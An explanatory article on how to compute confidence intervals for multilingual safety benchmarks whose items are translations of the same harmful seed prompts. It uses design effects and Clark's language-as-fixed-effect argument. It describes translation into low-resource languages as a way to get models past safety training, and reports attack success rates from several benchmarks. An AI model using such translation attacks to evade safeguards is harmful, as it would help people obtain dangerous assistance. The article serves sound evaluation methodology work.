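# Confidence intervals for safety benchmarks whose items are translations of the same prompts

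## What a translated safety benchmark contains

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts, mostly harmful requests, with a rule for deciding whether a model's answers are safe. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, and the benchmark measures how often the models fail to refuse. Researchers wrote most of the well-known sets in English. To test whether safety training carries over to other languages, they usually translate one of those sets, because recruiting native speakers to write new harmful requests is slow and expensive.

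Translating a few hundred requests into ten or twenty languages produces a benchmark with several thousand test items. Published results typically report the percentage of those items on which the model gave harmful help, and some add a confidence interval, a range around the percentage that allows for chance. The correct width of that range depends on how much separate evidence the items provide, and ten translations of one request may provide much less than ten unrelated requests.

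### From seed prompts to items

The original request is called the seed prompt, and each version of it that a model receives is a variant. In most benchmarks of this kind, the variants are the English original and its translations.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, MultiJail. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training.) Its 315 English prompts include 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of attack dialogues published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all the prompts into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese, and other native speakers checked a random part of the translations. The paper reports 3,150 samples, which is 315 prompts times ten languages, including English.

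Each prompt then went to ChatGPT and GPT-4 at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. Google Translate turned the answers into English, and GPT-4 graded each as safe, unsafe or invalid. The person or model that grades the answers is called the judge. Judges and translators both make mistakes, and these are a separate problem from the counting.

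The attack success rate is the share of responses that the judge grades as giving the harmful help requested. The outcome y_ij is 1 if seed i succeeds as an attack in language j, and 0 if it does not. With m seeds and k languages, the rate for language j is the sum of y_ij over the seeds, divided by m. The pooled rate is the sum of y_ij over all seeds and languages, divided by m × k. Deng and colleagues call this kind of figure the "unsafe rate". For ChatGPT, it was 0.63% in English (2 of 315 seeds), 28.25% in Bengali (89 of 315), and 10.19% on average over the nine non-English languages.

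Those percentages are out of date. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven later models on a small, quality-filtered part of MultiJail in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. MultiJail's design is less dated than its results, and newer benchmarks create even more items from each seed prompt.

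*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) starts from 385 harmful English prompts and pairs each with a harmless prompt in nearly the same wording. Both prompts then undergo four kinds of language change (plain translation is the baseline) in each of 18 languages, which gives 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts. Only the harmful half enters the attack success rate, which therefore covers 27,720 prompts, 72 for each original harmful prompt.

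*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for seven African languages, lists 986 prompts per language, derived from 543 English originals: 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts from an older benchmark, JailbreakBench, and 343 new ones written by data collectors in Nigeria. The 100 harmful prompts appear once in plain translation and once adapted with African names, places and institutions. The 343 new ones appear once in the African language and once in a mixture of that language and English. IsiXhosa lacks the mixed set, so there are 6,559 African-language prompts rather than 7 × 986. Whether an adapted prompt still counts as the same seed is partly a matter of judgement, since Akinode and colleagues note that the adapted versions are richer than their sources and not strictly equivalent.

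*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses templates to produce the MSafeTemp dataset. A model removes the phrases that make a request harmful, translates the rest, and fills the gaps in the target language. Each seed has three templates per language with five fillings each, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per seed in every language, plus benign and locally adapted versions. The evaluation part of the dataset contains 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, built from 200 seeds.

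| Benchmark | Seed prompts | What multiplies them | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail (2023) | 315 | 10 languages | 3,150 |
| Minionese (2026) | 385 | harmless twins, 4 language changes, 18 languages | 55,440 |
| TukaBench (2026) | 543 | 7 African languages, adapted and mixed-language versions | 6,559 |
| MSafeTemp, evaluation part (2026) | 200 | 60 languages, templates, fillings, benign and local versions | 216,486 |

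A reader can usually find the number of seeds (the English source items) in the methods section, but recomputing an interval also requires knowing which rows are translations of the same seed. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) kept the identifier of the English source on every translated row. Their collection includes 250 safety prompts and 370 real conversations in 11 languages, so it should have 2,750 prompt rows and 4,070 conversation rows. After several rounds of repair, only four conversation rows were missing. Anyone can sort such a file by identifier to find which translations are missing.

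### What counts as a success, and in which average

Two benchmarks may define attack success rate somewhat differently. For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort responses into jailbroken, refused and deflected, and counted only jailbroken responses as successes. Deflected responses miss the point of the request, often because the model did not understand it. For Minionese, Ifebi and colleagues count any coherent response that the judge model WildGuard does not classify as a refusal. An off-target answer in Yoruba could therefore count as a success in Minionese and a deflection in TukaBench. Averaged over sixteen models, the deflected share in TukaBench rises from 6.1% in English to 20.1% in the African languages, while the attack success rate rises only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

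Some benchmarks score responses on a scale rather than as yes or no. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 670 prompts, each in four languages, for a total of 2,680. It scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, then averaged these into a safety score, where higher is better. The same counting problem arises, but formulas for percentages need to be adapted.

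The pooled figure also depends on which languages go into it. Deng and colleagues leave English out of their average, while the all-language score in AIR-BENCH Live includes it as a quarter of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English there and 0.53 over all four languages, which puts its average in the other three at about 0.49. The pooled rate equals the plain average of the language rates only when every language contributes the same number of graded responses.

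### A worked dataset

As an example, an invented dataset has 300 seed prompts, each in 10 languages including English. The model under test gives one response to each of the 3,000 variants, and a judge grades every response, marking 600 as successful attacks. The pooled attack success rate is therefore 20%, close to the TukaBench average.

The natural layout is a table with one row per seed and one column per language. A 1 means that the attack succeeded.

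| Seed | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba | Zulu | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
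| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| … | | | | | | | | | | | … |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven rows shown contain 14 successes in 70 responses, again 20%, but nine of the 14 come from seed 2. Three of the seven seeds fail in all ten languages. If each response succeeded independently with a 20% chance, a row would have nine or more successes about four times in a million, and only about 32 of the 300 seeds would fail in all ten languages.

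In the invented dataset, the correlation between two outcomes that share a seed is 0.3, where 0 would mean no tendency to agree and 1 would mean that the variants of a seed always agree. At a 20% success rate, if an attack succeeded in one language, the chance that its translation into another language also succeeded is 44%, compared with 14% if the first attack failed.

### Why translations of one request agree

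Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the content of the request, which translation is supposed to preserve. A blatant request for something dangerous resembles thousands of examples from safety training, whatever language it is in. A borderline request may get an answer in nearly every language, and a strict judge may mark each of those answers as harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues say of their data that "every language, template, and fill of one seed inherits its content", and conclude that rows from the same seed are not independent.

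Ifebi and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. In three small open models, the main direction found with English prompts also worked in many other languages, but hardly at all in the five with the least training data, among them Yoruba and Zulu. This suggests that a refusal in English predicts refusal fairly well in French but poorly in Yoruba. Llama-3.1-8B complied with all the harmful Minionese prompts in plain Yoruba translation, so the outcome there does not depend on the seed.

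The MultiJail results allow a rough check on how strongly outcomes cluster by seed. Deng and colleagues report the share of seeds that got an unsafe answer in at least one language, which was 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4. If the outcomes for the nine translations of each seed had been independent, the paper's rates for each language imply that these shares would have been at least 62% and at least 42%. Both models gave unsafe answers on fewer seeds than independence would predict because the same seeds kept getting unsafe answers in different languages.

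A smaller experiment had a similar result. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 75 prompts in English and in five other languages. Fifty were plain requests and 25 came with a passage of context. The requests with context had the higher unsafe rate in each of the five other languages. Across those languages, 24 of 125 responses to requests with context were unsafe, compared with 11 of 250 for plain requests. These counts are small and a model graded the responses, but the kind of request evidently affected the unsafe rate in all five languages.

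### The naive interval

If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with 300 new seeds of the same kind, the attack success rate would vary a little. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The procedure's coverage is the share of repetitions in which its interval does contain the true value, and intervals that are too narrow have coverage below the stated 95%.

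For a percentage, the textbook recipe needs only two numbers, the rate p and the number of responses n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.20 and n = 3,000, the standard error is √(0.16 / 3,000) = 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points. In a bell curve, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, so the interval is 20% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.73 percentage points, or 18.6% to 21.4%. This is the naive interval, and one that allows for the shared seeds is wider.

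For comparison, a single language has 300 responses, one per seed. If its rate is also 20%, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from 15.5% to 24.5%. Pooling ten languages makes the interval about three times narrower, although the number of seeds is still 300.

In one published analysis, Gaikwad pools the five non-English languages to get 35 unsafe responses in 375 (9.3%) and compares them with 0 in 75 for English using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. The test counts the 375 responses as separate observations, though they come from 75 prompts.

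A single yes-or-no outcome has a variance, or average squared distance from its mean, of p × (1 − p). The average of n such outcomes has a variance of p × (1 − p) / n if the outcomes are independent. Dividing by n therefore assumes that knowing the result for a seed prompt in Spanish doesn't help predict the result for the same prompt in Thai.

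## Deciding what the confidence interval should generalise to

The correct width of a confidence interval depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. A second team could send the same 300 seed prompts to the model again or write 300 new ones of the same kind, and it could keep the ten languages or pick ten others. The target of inference is the quantity a claim is about, together with the population of prompts and languages the claim covers. An analyst has to decide on the target before choosing a formula.

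Psychologists had this argument half a century ago about experiments on words. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" criticised his field's statistics, and most of what he and his critics wrote applies to translated prompts with little change.

### Nouns, verbs and Clark's argument

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from a 1964 paper by Coleman. Two experimenters study a task with words, such as spelling or typing. One believes that people do better on nouns than on verbs, and the other believes the opposite. Over all English nouns and verbs, there is no difference. Each experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Each could repeat the finding with new participants and the same words, because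 one happened to draw easy nouns and the other easy verbs.

Clark's argument has five steps:

1. The researcher wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general, not only about the words on the list.
2. Words differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to being nouns or verbs. Two randomly drawn lists will therefore differ somewhat in average difficulty, even if the two classes do not.
3. Every participant sees the same lists, so this accidental difference turns up in everyone's results. Recruiting more participants measures it more precisely but does not shrink it.
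4. The usual test compared the difference between conditions only with the variation between participants.
5. A significant result on that test is therefore evidence that new participants would show the same difference on the same words. It does not show that other words would give the same result.

Suppose that response times to single words vary around their class average with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 50 milliseconds, and that each list has 20 words. Even with unlimited participants and no true difference between the classes, the difference between the two list averages has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds. With enough participants, a gap of that size will be statistically significant.

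In statistical terms, the researchers treated participants as a random effect and words as a fixed effect. The levels of a fixed effect are themselves of interest, such as the two drugs in a trial, while the levels of a random effect stand in for a larger population. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain that another run of the same experiment would have different participants but the same fixed effects. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed in the calculation and then as a sample in the conclusion.

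Step 1 concerns what the researcher wants to claim, while steps 2 to 4 are facts about words and experimental practice. A researcher who cares only about those 40 words commits no fallacy, so the target has to be decided first.

### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark's remedy used the F statistic, a ratio that compares the variation between conditions with the variation that chance alone would produce, so a large F is evidence of a real difference. Locker, Hoffman and Bovaird (2007), in *On the Use of Multilevel Modeling as an Alternative to Items Analysis*, describe two versions. For F1, psychologists average over words to get one mean per participant in each condition, then test the difference between conditions against its variation across participants. For F2, they average over participants to get one mean per word, then test the difference against the variation across words.

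Each version leaves out one kind of noise. Barr and colleagues explain that when the two conditions contain different words, a significant F1 means either that the conditions differ or that words vary in difficulty. A significant F2 means either that the conditions differ or that participants vary in their response to them. Words and participants can both vary when the conditions don't differ, so a finding can be a false positive even if both tests are significant. Many researchers nevertheless accepted a finding if it passed both.

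Clark's alternative combines the two:

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)

The formula is easier to understand when written with reciprocals, as 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2. Each F has one source of noise in its denominator, so adding the reciprocals adds the noise from participants to the noise from words. Min F′ is always smaller than both F1 and F2. It is called "min" because it is the lower bound of a fuller statistic, F′, which requires a response from every participant to every word. Calculating min F′ requires only the two published F values.

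Locker and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their example, 38 undergraduates saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a word. The 39 real words differed in, among other things, how common their similar-sounding neighbours were. That property gave F1 = 16.1 and F2 = 5.3, both comfortably significant. The combined value is 16.1 × 5.3 / 21.4 = 4.0, with a p-value of 0.053, just on the wrong side of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference.) To find it, one also needs the degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how much data stands behind the noise estimate:

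degrees of freedom = (F1 + F2)² / (F1²/n2 + F2²/n1)

Here n1 and n2 are the error degrees of freedom of F1 and F2. With 37 and 35, the formula gives 56.1, as in the published table.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) tested these statistics on simulated experiments by counting false positives, which are significant results where no true difference exists. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 each produced at least ten times as many as they should have. Requiring both to be significant still left the rate above the stated level. The statistics min F′ and F′ gave nearly the same answers, but both became very conservative when words varied little or participants responded alike. A conservative test produces fewer false positives than its stated level allows and misses more real effects.

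Barr and colleagues later ran a much larger simulation, with 100,000 datasets for each design. Each dataset had 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items. A valid test would have a false positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Different items in each condition (12 / 24 items) | Same items in every condition (12 / 24 items) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 42.1% / 33.9% | 17.6% / 13.9% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 6.3% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 7.2% |
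| min F′ | 4.4% / 4.5% | 2.7% / 3.1% |

Testing against participants alone was by far the worst method. Requiring both tests did better than its reputation suggests, but its error rate rose when the number of items doubled.

### Lost power and matched items

Wike and Church replied to Clark in 1976. They objected that experimenters choose their words and rarely draw them at random, a serious point answered below. They also objected that Clark's tests had too little statistical power and would miss too many real effects.

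The simulations by Barr and colleagues address that second complaint. With 24 items that appeared in both conditions, min F′ detected a true effect in 51% of datasets, and F1 detected it in 72%. But F1 also produced many false positives, and after a correction that held their rate to 5%, it detected the effect in only 51% of datasets, the same as min F′. Most of the power that researchers appeared to lose by abandoning F1 therefore came from its high false positive rate.

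Some of the loss was real, however. A mixed-effects model, a regression with both fixed and random effects, detected the same effect in 59% of datasets after the same correction. Wike and Church were right that min F′ is wasteful in this design, but the waste comes from the formula rather than from treating words as a sample.

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) raised a different objection in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They agreed with Clark that requiring both F1 and F2 to be significant produces too many false positives, but argued that the right analysis depends on the design, particularly on matching and counterbalancing. Matching means choosing words for the two conditions that resemble each other in length, frequency and so on. Counterbalancing means that every word appears in every condition, for different participants. Either way, word difficulty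 affects both conditions about equally, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them. Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides on the debate, reduces this advice to the rule that F1 is enough after careful matching or counterbalancing, and that min F′ is needed otherwise.

The right-hand column of the table tests that rule, because every item there appears in both conditions. With 24 items, F1's false-positive rate falls from 33.9% to 13.9%. The objection therefore has considerable merit, but the remaining rate is still almost three times too high because words can differ in how the condition affects them as well as in difficulty. If some words are much easier in condition A and others in condition B, the average difference depends on which words are on the list, however well the experimenter has balanced them.

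*A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses such a case, in which only some of the words in a counterbalanced design show the effect. How much this matters depends on the material. Barr and colleagues drew the amount of variation between words at random from a wide range, so 13.9% is an average over many simulated experiments, not a forecast for any real one. F1 would be valid if all words responded alike, but an experimenter can't know in advance whether they will, and balancing the lists doesn't make them do so.

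### From words to seed prompts

Clark's title is confusing in a multilingual setting because by "language" he meant the verbal materials of an experiment, its words and sentences. The publication list on Stanford University's *Herbert H. Clark* page files the paper under "Statistics with items as random effects", which describes its content better. In a translated benchmark, the seed prompts correspond to Clark's words, and English and Zulu are the conditions, like nouns and verbs in Coleman's example. Treating English and Zulu as fixed effects is correct for a claim about those two languages, although someone who reads the title quickly might conclude that it is a fallacy.

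The model under test is the equivalent of a participant. A benchmark run on one model has one participant, and collecting several responses to each prompt only adds data from that participant, whereas a study of sixteen models has sixteen participants. Comparing two languages in such a study, and judging the gap only by how much it varies from model to model, gives an F1 statistic. The result may hold for other models on the same prompts, but this analysis doesn't test whether it would hold for other prompts.

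In a fully translated benchmark, every seed appears in every language, which is the design that Raaijmakers and colleagues had in mind. The probability that seed i succeeds in language j can be split into four parts:

p_ij = μ + s_i + l_j + r_ij

Here μ is the overall average and s_i is how much more or less often than average seed i succeeds in general. The term l_j is the same for language j, and r_ij is the particular reaction of seed i to language j. Subtracting English from Zulu for one seed gives

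p_i,Zulu − p_i,English = (l_Zulu − l_English) + (r_i,Zulu − r_i,English)

The term s_i cancels because a seed that succeeds in every language raises both languages' rates equally, which does not change the gap. The reactions remain, and they would differ in another set of 300 seeds.

In the worked dataset, seed 2 succeeded in English but failed in Yoruba, and seed 6 did the reverse. If two languages both have a 20% success rate and the correlation between them is 0.3, about 26 of the 300 seeds should succeed in both, 206 in neither, and 67 in only one. With no correlation, 96 would succeed in only one. Sharing the seeds therefore makes a comparison between languages more precise, and a paired analysis takes advantage of that, but with 67 disagreements the measured difference can still vary considerably by chance.

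One response per prompt isn't enough to tell how many of the 67 are lasting reactions and how many happened by chance. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance gaps across 54 languages, has a similar limitation. It has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so its statistical model omits the effect specific to each combination, which couldn't be separated from residual noise. A claim about new seeds doesn't require this distinction, because lasting reactions and chance results both add to the variation between seeds.

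The pooled attack success rate is an average over the ten languages, so s_i enters ten times with the same sign instead of cancelling as it does in a difference between two languages. If the sample of seeds happens to include too many borderline requests, the rate goes up in all ten languages together, and the pooled rate goes up with them.

### Choosing the target

Seeds and languages can each be the whole subject of a claim or a sample from something larger, which gives four possible targets.

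| | These seeds | Seeds like them |
|---|---|---|
| **These languages** | "On these 300 requests in these ten languages, the model gave harmful help 20% of the time." | "On requests of this kind, the model gives harmful help about 20% of the time, averaged over these ten languages." |
| **Languages in general** | "If someone translated these 300 requests into other languages, the model would give harmful help about 20% of the time." | "The model gives harmful help on about 20% of requests of this kind, whatever the language." |

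All four sentences can be based on the same 600 successes in 3,000 responses, but they include different sources of variation. The top left cell includes only the variation that arises because the model might answer the same prompts differently on another run. The top right cell adds the choice of seeds, the bottom left adds the choice of languages, and the bottom right adds both.

The top left claim suits a regression test, where a developer runs the same prompts on every new version of a model to check for changes. It also suits a contract that names a benchmark and sets a threshold. Most readers of a safety benchmark also want to know how the model handles requests other than the 300 published ones, because people who intend to misuse it won't restrict themselves to those. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) describes the aim of benchmarking a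 language model as finding out how well it should perform on tasks similar to those in the dataset, which corresponds to the right-hand column.

The bottom row is much harder to support because a claim about languages in general treats the languages as the sample, and ten is a small sample. Suppose that true attack success rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, which is not extreme given that ChatGPT's rates in MultiJail ranged from under 1% to 28%. An average over ten randomly chosen languages then has a standard error of at least 8/√10 = 2.5 points, however many seeds there are. With ten languages, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.26, so the margin is at least 5.7 points either way.

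Benchmark developers don't choose languages at random. They pick some with many speakers, some with little training data, and some for which they can find translators. There are roughly 7,000 living languages, and it's hard to describe a population of them from which Spanish, Thai and Zulu would be a typical sample. In most cases it is more honest to treat the languages as fixed, name them, and report the rate for each.

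Analysts also sometimes treat language effects as random to get steadier estimates for the languages in the study. *DEPART* covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, which yields hundreds of pairwise combinations. Estimating each one separately would overfit, so the analysis models the combinations as random effects, which pulls the estimates for poorly measured ones towards zero. Using random effects for this purpose doesn't by itself justify a claim about languages outside the study.

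### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice between the two columns explicit. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues estimated both quantities for 22 language models on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual.

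The two estimates for a given model are usually close, but according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the items. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to the same summary, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n is valid for generalized accuracy, at least where the items are separate questions, but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

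One language from the invented dataset shows why. Its 300 seeds have a 20% success rate, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Suppose that 210 of the seeds never succeed and each of the other 90 succeeds two times out of three. The variance of a single outcome is 0.16, of which 0.093 comes from differences between seeds and 0.067 from randomness in the response to a given seed. Only the second part matters for a claim about these 300 seeds, so the standard error is √(0.067/300), or 1.5 points. For a claim about seeds like them, both parts matter and the standard error is the full 2.3 points.

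Collecting ten responses per seed instead of one reduces the standard error for benchmark accuracy to about 0.5 points, but the standard error for generalized accuracy only to 1.8. Any number of further responses would lower the latter by at most a fraction of a point, because they provide no information about seeds outside the benchmark.

By the same reasoning, the naive interval for all 3,000 responses, 18.6% to 21.4%, fits neither column. For these seeds in these languages it is too wide, because it counts differences between prompts as noise even though the prompts are fixed. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, as it roughly does at temperature 0, the 20% has no sampling uncertainty. For seeds like these the interval is too narrow, and the NIST result about the common recipe doesn't justify it, because translations of one request are not separate questions.

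Economists have worked through a similar choice for data that fall into clusters, such as workers in the same town. In "When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" (2023), Alberto Abadie and colleagues argued that correlation within clusters does not by itself justify an adjustment. The decision depends on how the data arose. An adjustment is needed if the clusters in the study are a sample from a larger population of clusters, or if the experimenter assigned treatments to whole clusters.

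In a translated benchmark, the translations of each seed form a cluster. Every seed appears in every language, so language is not assigned by seed, and only the question about sampling remains. A correlation of 0.3 between translations of the same seed calls for a wider interval only if the claim extends beyond these 300 seeds.

Abadie and colleagues also showed that the usual adjustment can be far too large when the study includes a sizeable share of all clusters. Suppose a company tests a random 300 of the 400 forbidden requests in its catalogue. If the claim is about the catalogue, the part of the standard error that comes from choosing seeds is multiplied by √(1 − 300/400), which is one half. This reduction does not apply if the claim is about harmful requests in general, because the catalogue is itself only a sample of them.

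### Prompts that nobody sampled at random

The remaining objection, from Wike and Church, is that experimenters don't draw their materials at random. It applies fully to safety benchmarks, whose developers reuse older collections or ask people to write new prompts. They couldn't have drawn a random sample of harmful requests, because no list of all such requests exists. One might conclude that the seeds are not a sample of anything and that the analyst should treat them as fixed.

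The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't justify a narrow interval around a broad claim. An author who treats the seeds as fixed can report the narrower interval, but it supports claims only about those seeds, not about how the model handles harmful requests in general. If the seeds are an unrepresentative sample, the broad claim is less certain than it would be with a random sample, so its interval should be wider.

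Psychologists don't usually draw their participants at random either. The 38 people in the experiment by Locker and colleagues were undergraduates at a university, but researchers treat such participants as a sample from the people they might have recruited in the same way. Seeds can be treated similarly, with "seeds like these" meaning the requests that the same writers, sources and selection rules could have produced on another occasion. This population is hypothetical, so a report should describe how the seeds were produced to let readers judge what the population includes.

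An interval on this reading covers only the chance variation in which prompts were drawn. If the writers avoided some type of request, every repetition would avoid it too, and the interval would not reflect the omission. Its width is therefore best treated as a minimum. Reporting the rate separately for each source or type of harm gives some idea of the variation the interval leaves out. If prompts from two sources have very different rates, the pooled rate depends heavily on the proportion from each, and a benchmark with a different mixture will give a different result. A second benchmark written by other people is a stronger check than any calculation on the first.

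### The fallacy in claims about GPT-4

Ball, Chen and Herley, at Microsoft Research, applied Clark's argument to language models in 2024. Researchers were debating whether GPT-4 could count, sort and multiply. Ball and colleagues gave it these tasks with randomly generated inputs, usually 500 for each version of a task, and collected about 37,000 responses. Because a program generated the inputs, they were random samples from a known population, unlike the items in any safety benchmark.

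In one task GPT-4 had to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 items, each of them either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48.2% of the time. By the textbook formula the margin of error is 4.4 points, for an interval from about 44% to 53%. Then Ball and colleagues made changes that would hardly matter to a person:

| Version of the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% |
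| List before the question instead of after it | 76.2% |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach" | 29.6% |
| "Mango" makes up about 70% of the list instead of half | 30.8% |

Each of the three new results lies far outside the interval for the original. The effects were even larger for sorting: GPT-4 correctly ordered 88% of lists of 21 numbers, but only 15% when each number came with a person's name.

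These figures come from an old model and don't show what current models can do, but the statistical lesson still applies. The interval of 44% to 53% was correct for new lists of mangoes and peaches in that wording. It was far too narrow as a measure of GPT-4's ability to count, because the study behind it would have varied the lists but not the wording. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound whenever other sources of variation exist.

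Translated benchmarks have both kinds of variation. A translator makes different small choices in each of the 300 prompts, so these choices differ from seed to seed and enter the reaction r_ij. An interval that allows for variation between seeds accounts for their effect. Other choices are the same for every prompt: the translation system for each language, the instructions to the model, and the judge. Their effect could be as large as that of moving a list from the end of a question to the beginning, and resampling seeds will not show it. Researchers should either vary these choices or name them in any claim that depends on them.

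For the invented dataset, a reasonable target is the top right cell of the table: the kind of requests the 300 seeds represent, in these ten languages, with this model, these translation methods and this judge. The seeds are a random effect and the languages are fixed. The width of the interval then depends on how strongly the ten responses to each seed are correlated.

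## Working out how many independent observations there are

The invented dataset provides more evidence about requests like its 300 seeds than 300 independent responses would, but less than 3,000 would. The exact figure depends on how closely the responses to the same seed agree.

### The design effect

A single outcome with success rate p has variance σ² = p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 20%. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes that share a seed. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is therefore ρ × σ².

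Suppose each seed has L variants. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. One seed has L outcomes and L × (L − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of successes has the variance

L × σ² + L × (L − 1) × ρ × σ²

Dividing the number of successes by L gives the seed's average, and divides the variance by L²:

variance of one seed's average = (σ² / L) × (1 + (L − 1) × ρ)

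The pooled attack success rate is the average of m such seed averages. If the seeds are independent of one another, averaging over them divides the variance by m:

variance of the pooled rate = σ² / (m × L) × (1 + (L − 1) × ρ)

The first part, σ² / (m × L), is the variance for m × L independent responses. The factor 1 + (L − 1)ρ is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, which defined it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by its variance under simple random sampling. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective number of observations.

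If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and all 3,000 responses count as independent observations. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 10, the effective number is 300, and the nine translations of each English prompt add no information. With ρ = 0.3, as in the invented dataset, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the effective number is 3,000 / 3.7, or about 811. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, rising from 0.73 to 1.40 percentage points.

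In the formula, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of languages, so the correlation can vary between pairs. English and Spanish might agree closely, for example, and English and Yoruba hardly at all. The formula also assumes that the seeds are independent. If two seeds ask for nearly the same thing, the true effective number of observations is lower than the formula gives.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to safety prompts built from shared templates. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 prompts and 3.4 for clusters of 25.

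The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate units. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *GYROval*, from a test of cultural values. They put 225 short scenarios to 20 models, 30 or 50 times each, at temperature 0. The models nearly always repeated their answers, so the median ρ was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, equivalent to between 214 and 296 independent ones.

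At the other extreme, clustering can have almost no effect on the variance. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Prompts there rarely recur, so L is close to 1, and so is the design effect, whatever the correlation. Allowing for shared prompts left the variance practically unchanged.

### The ceiling on adding languages

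With m seed prompts, L language versions of each, and a correlation of ρ between results on versions of the same prompt, the effective number of independent observations is m × L / (1 + (L − 1)ρ). As L grows, this number approaches m / ρ. For 300 seed prompts and a ρ of 0.3, the limit is 1,000.

| Languages | Responses | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |
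| 2 | 600 | 1.3 | 462 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 2.2 | 682 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3.7 | 811 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 6.7 | 896 |
| 60 | 18,000 | 18.7 | 963 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1,000 |

The second language adds 162 effective observations. Going from 20 languages to 60 adds only 67 and requires 12,000 more responses. The evaluation part of MSafeTemp has more than 200,000 prompts but only 200 seeds. If ρ were 0.3 there too, its pooled attack success rate could be no more precise than one estimated from 667 unrelated prompts.

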